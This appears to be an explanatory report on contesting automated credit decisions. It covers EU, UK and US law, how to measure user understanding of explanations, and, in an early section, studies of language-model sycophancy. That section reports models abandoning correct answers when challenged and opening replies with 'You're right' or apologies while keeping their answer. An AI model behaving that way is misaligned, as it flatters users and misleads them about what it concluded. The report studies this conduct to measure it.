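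| Model and test | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, academic | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

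With room to work through the question again, the Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, and the challenge improved their overall accuracy. They still abandoned about one in eight right answers. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% even of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%, and it failed to correct 57% of its wrong answers even with long replies.

A challenge raises accuracy overall only if:

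initial accuracy < correction rate ÷ (correction rate + abandonment rate)

For OLMo-2 on the science test, the right-hand side is 74.2%, and the model was already right 76.6% of the time. The estimated loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the rule follows from arithmetic. The more accurate a model is, the more right answers a challenge puts at risk and the fewer mistakes it can correct.

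Making a model less likely to change its answers doesn't solve the problem. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. This test didn't let the model reason before answering. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference in a test with short replies.

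Larger models, and models trained to reason before answering, may do better. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found both kinds more resistant to repeated disagreement. In its debates, OpenAI's o3-mini changed its position an average of only 0.01 times. But a model that never changed its position, even when the objection was right, would score even better. Lee's approach avoids this problem because it also counts corrections, but it covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters and a challenge that contains no reason.

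### What a changed answer shows

If the card applicant objects to a chatbot's refusal and it changes its answer, the change doesn't prove that she was right. In Lee's longer test of Qwen3-4B, about 660 of the 1,000 first answers were right and 340 were wrong. After the challenge, the model changed about 90 of the right answers and corrected about 147 of the wrong ones. On the science test, OLMo-2 changed about 49 right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 43 wrong ones.

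When Qwen3-4B changes its answer after an objection, that is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. At least 62% of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 34% of all its answers. But the change is no evidence that the objection was sound, because the objection was the same every time and gave no reason. The model may have found the mistake when it worked through the question again, or it may have changed its answer only because of the objection.

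Most real objections include a reason, though it may be empty. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in longer conversations, includes objections that begin "Most sources indicate that" and give an answer but no source. To test whether the applicant's reason mattered, the lender could rerun the conversation twice, once with only "Are you sure?" and once with a reason it knows is false. If the chatbot changes its answer every time, her reason probably didn't cause the change. Even if the answer changes only when she mentions the three closed loans, someone still has to check with the other lenders that she closed them, because a false statement in the same words could have the same effect.

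When a model keeps its answer, that doesn't show the objection was bad either, and the reply may not make clear that the answer is unchanged. In 80% of the cases where OLMo-2 had been right on the academic test, it kept its answer but began its reply with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often respond ambiguously when users get facts wrong. In its study of 300 crowdworkers, the structure and phrasing of a model's reply were related to how well it corrected people's beliefs. If a lender's chatbot apologizes to the applicant and then upholds the refusal, she may stop reading at the apology and never send her bank statements.

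## What does the law let people demand and challenge?

If the card applicant lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights to get information about an automated decision and to contest it.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and get a copy. If the company makes automated decisions, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or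 consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision. But a lender can't always avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

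The GDPR doesn't specify what a company must do with an objection. Freiesleben and colleagues quote two legal scholars who call the right to contest "barely articulated". According to *Conceptualising Contestability*, guidance on the GDPR suggests that the company should review its own decision, but doesn't say how.

### The €10 phone contract

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because it uses that word only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. The credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. It told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled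 in 2019 that this didn't explain the score, but D&B gave her no further information.

When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert listed the data about her that D&B had used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also said D&B should provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The court already suspected that this account was false, because the information D&B had given CK showed very good credit standing, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

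The Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data D&B used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. D&B also can't use the complexity of its system as a reason for refusing to explain it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

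That suggestion describes a counterfactual or a set of ICE curves. The Court says this right is mainly meant to help people contest decisions, but a counterfactual usually helps the card applicant more with her next application than with challenging the last decision. The requirement to show which data the company used may be more useful for contesting the decision. Under that requirement, it seems that the bank that would have approved a woman's loan if she had been a man couldn't give her an explanation that left out its use of her gender.

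The words "actually applied" also mean that an explanation has to be faithful. But the Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check this for herself, and the Court of Justice didn't include that in its answer. It said she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that D&B must explain any difference between its actual assessment and the result it gave her. That difference was visible only because D&B's account made her look creditworthy after a refusal, and a false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to catch.

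D&B had argued that telling CK more would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company can't withhold information just by claiming this. It must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information that contains other people's data. EU law therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

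### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential services. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

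Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a refusal by a loan officer who used the card formula. But it is narrower in that it doesn't let people contest the decision or have it reviewed. An explanation of the system's role might amount to little more than "the officer treats a score below 50 as a reason to refuse".

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, and those for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date.

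But few people may be able to use it yet. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that its system won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

A second obstacle, which may last longer, is that the amended Article 111 applies the Act to organizations that supply or use older high-risk systems "only if" the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means that a lender whose scoring system was in use before December 2027 would not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until it significantly changed the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the Omnibus's preamble justifies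 it by the needs of companies that sell such systems. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Companies no longer need a contract, consent or specific legal authority for most of these decisions, but stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about a significant automated decision and let them state their case, have a human intervene and contest the decision. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a lender can't avoid these duties by having an officer approve every refusal without reading it. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but don't have to follow it.

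In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, the lender must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days, and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her how to request them. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

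The commentary also lets the lender choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant either with everyone who applied or with people who scored at or just above the cut-off. As with attributions, this choice can change which reason comes first. When the card applicant is compared with the average customer, her loans count most against her. But if people near the cut-off average an 80% payment rate and 4.5 loans, her late payments count most, because her loans then lower her score by only 2 points, while her payment rate still lowers it by 10. With only two inputs, the lender would probably list both, but with 50, the comparison group could determine which reasons she saw.

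American law gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. But if the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to know which agency supplied it, get a free copy and dispute any errors. The agency then has to investigate, usually within 30 days. If the report still lists three loans she has closed, the right to dispute errors is the one she needs most. The lender doesn't have to reopen its decision after a correction, so she may have to apply again.

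### What happens after an objection

Even a clear right to contest a decision is of little use if nobody handles the objection properly. *Conceptualising Contestability* used responses to a 2019 Australian government paper on AI ethics to examine what people wanted from this process. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 mentioned appeals, remedies or related ideas. Many of these submitters wanted contestability to be an enforceable legal right, because companies could ignore a voluntary principle. They also wanted remedies such as a new decision or compensation, and many favoured review by an independent body. Some called for class actions, which would spread the cost and suit cases where a system harms a whole group.

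Several submissions asked for human review, but National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers can be biased and inconsistent. Adobe said internal reviews could burden small businesses. The submissions treated an explanation as necessary for a challenge, but they gave few details of what it should contain and none of how someone would request a review. Most came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what rejected applicants want.

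*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes learning from administrative law, the rules under which people challenge government decisions. In Australia, good practice is for agencies to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before it is made. The decision notice tells them how to seek a review, and they can request a statement of the facts found, the evidence and the reasons. Normally the agency reviews its own decision first. An outside body may then examine the facts and make a new decision. A court can decide only whether the process was lawful and, if it wasn't, order the agency to decide again.

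An early warning that listed five open loans would let the card applicant correct her file before the lender refused her. After a refusal, she would need someone to review the facts, because a lender can follow a lawful process and still rely on a file with errors. A reviewer who only reruns the formula on the same file will get 38 again. Lyons and colleagues chose these features informally, based on the lead author's experience in law and government, and didn't test them on an automated system.

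*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) gives a European view, based on interviews with 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. The experts sorted 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting a decision. They also discussed the French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the perspectives of the agency and an imaginary claimant whom the algorithm had flagged.

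Drawing on these interviews, Schmude and colleagues distinguish a description of how a system works from a justification for using it. A claimant who receives only the description may learn why the algorithm flagged her, but not why the agency is entitled to treat people this way. The experts thought individual challenges mostly serve individual interests and collective action is more likely to change a system. Some also saw a need for routes outside the courts, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. One said people need help to exercise the right to contest properly. The researchers found participants partly through their own networks and didn't interview any claimants, so the interviews are evidence of what specialists expect to go wrong but can't establish how often it does.

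Figures on how often people challenge automated decisions are scarce. None of the laws described here requires lenders to publish how many people contest a refusal or how many succeed. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about content moderation, which combines automated and human decisions. Of these users, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some who hadn't appealed said they didn't know how or expected no reply, and some who had appealed never got a reply. The paper doesn't report how many appeals succeeded, and credit applicants may behave differently. But the survey shows why a low number of complaints doesn't prove that a lender's decisions are sound.

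### Reasons to disclose little

Freiesleben and colleagues observe that a company often has little incentive to give people evidence against its own decisions. Every successful challenge takes up the company's time and may expose it to liability. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. She had a final judgment in her favour in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what D&B owed her.

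Secrecy can do more harm when a job is at stake. Houston's school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and ended some of their contracts because of the results. The teachers couldn't check their ratings because the company that designed the system refused to release its code or methods. Twelve teachers and their union argued that this violated their right to due process. A 2017 ruling allowed the claim to go to trial, and the case then settled, which is a more limited result than Lyons and colleagues suggest when they report that the argument succeeded.

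Some limits on disclosure are legitimate. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would have included other people's data. A scoring formula can be commercially valuable, and publishing it may help people game it. Answering objections also costs money, and one expert in Schmude and colleagues' study predicted that institutions that explained their decisions properly would be "submerged by requests". Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training several equally good models, checking each for fairness and considering every new fact an applicant submits would be demanding for a lender. But they argue that the right to contest is effectively meaningless without such evidence, and that an organization that can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

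None of these objections justifies hiding the applicant's own file from her. Telling her that the lender's records list five loans in her name reveals neither the formula nor anyone else's data, and it costs very little. The case for keeping the formula secret is stronger. The Court of Justice's solution lets a judge or regulator examine it without publishing it, but this helps only people who complain to a regulator or go to court.

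### How much evidence the law already provides

Freiesleben and colleagues identify kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision, and argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to that evidence. They qualify this with "arguably" when they make the case, but not in their closing discussion. The support for their claim is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

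| Evidence | Support in EU law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data the lender used about her | Article 15 gives her access and a copy | Little |
| Relevant facts the system ignored | Article 22 lets her express her point of view | A rule on how much weight the lender must give them |
| Results for different inputs | The Court accepts this as a possible form of explanation | A right to choose the inputs herself |
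| How many equally good models would approve her | The preamble says that companies should minimize errors | A duty to train other models or report their results |

The evidence most likely to help the applicant is therefore also the evidence she has the strongest right to see. The Court of Justice says that access under Article 15 must let people check that their data are correct, and the GDPR separately gives them the right to have errors corrected.

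Her claim to the results of other models is the weakest. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles her to an explanation of the procedure actually applied, which doesn't include models the lender never used. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the GDPR preamble's call to minimize errors, but a lender could minimize them without telling her about other models. Also, the preamble guides how courts read the regulation's articles but doesn't create rights by itself. Her claim would be stronger if the lender had averaged several models to produce her score, since their disagreement would then be part of the procedure.

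They also conclude that standard explanations alone don't satisfy the right to contest, and that a lender who offers nothing else hasn't made an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The ruling partly conflicts with this, because it suggests that telling people how changes in their data would alter the result, as counterfactuals do, can satisfy Article 15. But Article 22 also requires the lender to provide human intervention and let the applicant contest the decision, and an explanation can't replace either. If a loan officer genuinely made the decision, the applicant has no rights under Article 22 but can still ask to see her file.

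## What would show that users understand an explanation correctly?

Suppose the card lender redesigns its refusal letter and wants to know whether applicants understand the new one. It has to decide what applicants can do only if they understand the letter. Researchers mostly use five kinds of measure, but a person could do well on any of them without understanding the explanation.

| Measure | What the person does | How someone could pass anyway |
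|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Rates her own understanding | By feeling confident |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the system's output | By adding up the figures on the screen |
| Stating the rule | Describes how the system decides | By repeating words from the explanation |
| Out-of-scope questions | Says which questions the explanation can't answer | By choosing "cannot tell" every time |
| Reliance | Accepts or rejects outputs | By checking the facts some other way |

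The lender also has to decide whom to test and on what. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* summarizes Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation. **Application-grounded** evaluation tests explanations with experts on real tasks, such as loan officers working through actual files. **Human-grounded** evaluation uses simplified tasks, such as asking online volunteers to predict scores. **Functionally grounded** evaluation scores the explanation by calculation, without human participants, for example by deleting the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes.

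Most machine-learning research uses the third level, partly because user studies are slow and expensive. Improving a calculated score matters to applicants only if it leads to better understanding, and until recently nobody had tested this link by controlling how faithful the explanations were.

### Predicting the system's output

In forward simulation, the researcher hides the system's output and asks people to predict it. Hiding the output isn't enough when people can calculate it from the explanation. Anyone who sees the average score of 60 and the card applicant's attributions of −10 and −12 can work out that she scored 38, without knowing anything about how the system treats loans.

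In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Everyone who had attributions, shown as bars, learned to compare the bars on each side and pick the side with more. In a later experiment with 335 people, the researchers removed the attributions for part of the test. Between 32% and 65% of participants, depending on the dataset, still seemed to estimate the bars from memory and add them up. The others went back to watching a few inputs they thought mattered.

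A fairer test therefore gives people new cases without the explanation. People who had practised with explanations generally did better on it than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the system beyond how to add.

Another way to avoid the shortcut is to use an explanation that shows where to look but not what to conclude. Baer, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which tests whether more faithful explanations help people predict better. They simulated the AI, so they knew the true reason for each decision. Their 200 participants saw line graphs that fluctuated at random, except for one added peak or valley. The AI labelled graphs with an added peak Class A and graphs with an added valley Class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one.

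For one group, the heatmap highlighted the right region, apart from some added noise. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the right region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the class of 20 graphs with feedback and then 20 more without. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Explanation correct | People | Average prediction accuracy | Named the right rule |
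|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The comparison between the top two groups, at 100% and 85% correctness, was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each difference, one to detect any drop in accuracy and one to rule out a drop of 10 points or more (two extra mistakes in 20). Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but neither test gave a clear result. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the last 15% of correctness may matter a lot or not at all.

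Accuracy fell significantly from the 100% group to the 70% and 55% groups, and from the 85% group to the 70% group. It fell by only 1.9 points between the 70% and 55% groups, and the researchers could rule out a 10-point drop. They suggest a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But the 70% group averaged only 4.4 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so the study had almost no chance of finding a 10-point drop there.

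The low scores also don't prove that people failed to learn the rule. The heatmaps in the final test were as inaccurate as the ones in the practice round, so a participant who knew that peaks meant Class A could still have looked at the wrong peak. Giving everyone fully correct heatmaps in the final test would keep heatmap errors from lowering the scores of people who had learned the rule.

Many participants predicted poorly even when the explanations were fully correct. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, but many of the others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading.

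### Stating the rule and rating one's own understanding

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 best predictors in the 100% group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Nearly half of the people who passed the prediction test therefore failed to name the rule. Baer and colleagues suggest that these people may have learned to use the heatmap without an accurate idea of the rule, or may have known the rule but could not put it into words.

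Some people also named the right rule but predicted poorly. In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who named the right rule predicted less than 80% of the graphs correctly. Some of this may be noise, because even a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. Slightly misplaced heatmaps may also have led people who knew the rule to the wrong part of the graph.

Which ability matters depends on what the user wants to do. If the card applicant can predict that a sixth loan would lower her score, she knows enough not to take one out. To object that the lender counts a furniture loan the same as a mortgage, she must be able to state the rule.

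Self-ratings are much easier to collect than either measure, but they were a poor guide to both. In the 100% group, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although both groups predicted little better than chance.

When the explanations were fully correct, the five ratings had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with prediction accuracy. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. When the researchers split the group with fully correct explanations by accuracy, they found a link only among people who had predicted at least 80% of the graphs correctly. The two subgroups were small, so the estimates are rough. Still, they suggest that ratings are least useful for identifying the people a lender most needs to find, those who received a bad explanation or failed to learn from a good one. Similarly,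 in the 2023 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people's confidence was a fair guide to their accuracy only on statements that the explanation gave enough information to judge.

People's ratings of how much they rely on a system also don't closely match their behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that these ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with how often people followed the AI's advice and 0.26 with how often they used its explanations. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in following advice and 7% in using explanations.

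### Questions that the explanation can't answer

A person can predict a system's outputs well and still draw conclusions that the explanation she was given doesn't support. To catch this, a test has to include questions that the explanation can't answer, as the Navigator experiment by Xuan and colleagues did. Six of its ten questions were unanswerable, so anyone who chose "cannot tell" every time, without looking at the explanation, would have scored 60%. People who had only a note averaged less than 50% with either explanation.

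An overall score can therefore reward blanket suspicion. A better measure compares how often people choose "cannot tell" when they should with how often they choose it when they shouldn't:

discrimination = share of unanswerable questions answered "cannot tell" − share of answerable questions answered "cannot tell"

Here are three imaginary people who take the ten-question test. The careful reader's one mistake on an answerable question was to choose "cannot tell".

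| | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, correct | Overall | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "cannot tell" | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 60% | 0 points |
| Never says "cannot tell" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 40% | 0 points |
| Fairly careful reader | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 60% | 25 points |

Anyone who picks "cannot tell" at random also averages zero on discrimination. But a person could score 100 points on discrimination and still get every answerable question wrong, so a study should report discrimination alongside accuracy on each kind of question.

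Reporting both parts shows that, for attributions, the Navigator did more than make people suspicious. Even if every mistake on the answerable questions was a "cannot tell", Navigator users averaged at least 46 points in discrimination, while the group with only a note can't have averaged more than 29.

Studies also need to control for the wording of the questions, since unanswerable questions may simply sound harder. The Navigator experiment asked the same five kinds of question about both explanations, and four kinds could be answered from only one of them. For example, only the ICE curves showed what would happen if an input changed. The fifth kind, about how the system treats all applicants, couldn't be answered from either explanation.

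However, the test asked each participant about only one kind of explanation. Someone in the attribution group could have passed by learning that questions about changes are always trick questions, without understanding why. A stricter test would ask each person the same questions twice, once with attributions and once with ICE curves, so that anyone relying on this shortcut would get them wrong with the ICE curves.

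### Following and rejecting advice

If a loan officer understands an AI's explanations, that should show in which outputs he accepts. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for experiments in which people decide alone, see the AI's output and then decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines the terms, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same formulas in an experiment on diagnosing colds, influenza and dengue.

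**Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person then switched to the right answer ÷ all such cases

**Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all such cases

Suppose three officers judge the same 100 applications. Working alone, each officer judges 70 correctly, and the system judges 80 correctly. Each officer and the system are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the system is right in another 20 cases, and only the officer is right in the remaining 10.

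| | Always follows the system | Never changes his mind | Decides case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when only the system was right | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Held firm when only he was right | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 70% | 80% |

The officer who always follows the system is as accurate in the end as the one who decides case by case, so final accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Adding the two reliance measures and subtracting 100 gives another discrimination score, which is 0 for the officers who always or never follow the system and 40 for the one who decides case by case.

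*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments to see which measures researchers use. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance. The review included only experiments with some objective measure of appropriate reliance, so such measures are probably less common in the wider field.

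Over-reliance usually means accepting wrong output, but this definition can include people who don't rely on the system at all. The officer who never changes his mind agrees with 10 of the system's 20 wrong outputs, so he counts as over-reliant on half of them even though he ignores the system. The relative measures avoid this by leaving out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start.

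Definitions of over-reliance also vary. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. The officer who always follows the system has an over-reliance of 33% by that formula, but 100% by the usual definition. *Explain To Decide* (2023) adds that judging how much reliance is appropriate requires knowing how accurate the person and the AI each are.

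An explanation can improve one of the relative measures and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the fall in relative self-reliance could be between 1.0% and 24.6%.

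If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise a combined score for appropriate reliance, even if they also follow more of its wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which isn't a significant difference. The paper found no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

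The relative measures have problems too. They require people to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review asked for one at least some of the time. Deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the results may not apply to an officer who sees the refusal before he opens the file. The measures also discard most of the data. Relative self-reliance uses only 10 of the 100 cases above, so in an experiment with ten cases per person, it would use an average of one case per person.

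Good reliance doesn't prove understanding, since the officer may have stuck to his decision only because he phoned another lender. Only four of the 22 experiments asked participants to rate how well they understood the advice.

### Simulated users

Because testing people is expensive, some researchers have tried to simulate them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned the strategies from their interviews into a computer model called CoAX. Each virtual participant stores past cases, loses older ones over time and compares a new case with those that remain. It then applies one strategy, such as adding up attributions or looking at only a few inputs.

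The virtual participants' accuracy correlated at 0.99 with that of the 335 people. But the researchers had tuned the virtual participants on the same people's answers, so the match doesn't show that CoAX could predict how a new group would do. The comparison with simpler simulations is also less favourable to CoAX than the paper suggests. CoAX fitted people's answers more closely, but it has more parameters to adjust. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better), it scored 25.7 when people had attributions. Two of the three simpler simulations did better, at 22.3 and 21.3, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best.

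CoAX is more useful for producing ideas to test. Its simulations of the wine task suggest that, as inputs are added, people's predictions get worse without explanations and improve with attributions. The improvement may have occurred only because the virtual participants had more attribution bars to add up. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say conclusive claims still require real user studies.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) replaced human participants with language models that can also read images. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human studies. The tasks were improving a classifier, learning to predict outcomes, making decisions with AI advice, rating plans for getting a loan and rating a recommended film. For four of the studies, the researchers checked whether the models' results ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people's results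 had. For the loan plans, they checked whether the models, like people, preferred plans that required smaller changes.

The average correlation was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.88 and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 0.31. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and three items in random order produce a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time, so these averages are only limited evidence of agreement. The learning study provides stronger evidence, with eight of the 14 models reproducing the human order exactly. But the models probably shared much of their training data, so they aren't 14 independent tests. In the classifier study, two Claude models had correlations of −0.5.

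According to Kenny and colleagues, models should rank explanations in the same order as people do if the models' scores are off by about the same amount for each explanation. In the human version of the learning study, people got 63.6% right with counterfactuals and 59.0% right in the control condition. If a model scored 25 points higher than people did with counterfactuals and 28 points higher in the control condition, the order would stay the same. If the differences were 25 and 31 points, the order would reverse. But nobody can measure these errors for a new explanation without testing people on it.

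None of the five tasks tested whether the reader had drawn an out-of-scope inference, and simulations may be particularly bad at detecting this. A simulated participant in CoAX can make only the mistakes that its designers have programmed. A language model may fail to make mistakes that people do make. All nine people in Xuan and colleagues' interviews ranked inputs by their ICE curves, but a model trained on textbooks about explanation methods might not make that mistake. Simulated users could help a lender choose which two of ten draft letters to test, a role close to the one that Kenny and colleagues propose, but they can't show that applicants understand the letter the lender sends.

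### A test of challenging

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how people rely on AI when they can contest its output. The following test is a proposal based on the measures above and has no results of its own.

The researcher starts with a system whose workings are fully known, such as the card formula, and a set of closed files for which the right decisions are also known. She then plants faults in some of the cases, and must vary faults in the explanation separately from faults in the decision. In the heatmap experiment, the simulated AI was always right, and Baer and colleagues recommend varying both kinds of fault in future work.

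| Explanation | Refusal | A justified objection |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Correct | None |
| Faithful | Wrong, because the file lists loans she has closed | "She has two loans, not five" |
| Unfaithful | Correct | "The system doesn't use income" |
| Unfaithful | Wrong | Either or both of these |

Participants need some way to find each fault, or the test would only measure guessing. For the closed loans, that could be a bank statement. For the false reason, it could be a list of the system's inputs or the chance to run the system on altered data.

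For each case, participants say whether they object and, if so, to what and why. An objection counts as justified only if it names the planted fault. The researcher then reports the share of faulty cases that received a justified objection and the share of sound cases that received any objection. Suppose the lender compares its old and new letters on 20 faulty cases and 20 sound ones.

| | Old letter | New letter |
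|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases with a justified objection | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound cases with an objection | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Difference | 40 points | 40 points |

The new letter seems mostly to have made people readier to object, because the difference between the rates of justified and unjustified objections is the same for both letters. It would look much better if the lender counted only justified objections. The increase in unjustified objections would matter even more in practice, where faults are rarer. If 10 of 1,000 refusals were faulty, the same rates would produce 5 justified and 99 unjustified objections with the old letter, and 8 justified and 396 unjustified with the new one. The lender should therefore look at both rates as well as the difference. It also needs a group who get the file but no explanation. If they find as many closed loans as everyone else, the explanation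 hasn't helped with that fault.

Each objection then goes to a reviewer who follows the lender's normal procedure and doesn't know which cases contain faults. The researcher counts how many wrong refusals and how many correct refusals the reviewer reverses. If participants find the closed loans and the reviewer still upholds the refusals, the lender needs to fix its review process rather than rewrite the letter again.

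The participants should be the people who will use the explanations. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, often doing tasks unrelated to what they knew. Loan officers can work through 40 files each, but a real applicant has only one refusal, so researchers would have to compare large groups of applicants. An applicant also has a reason to object even when she thinks the lender is right, since she might get the card. Researchers could ask her privately what she believes is wrong and pay her for accuracy, which would help them distinguish a misunderstanding from a reasonable attempt to get the card.

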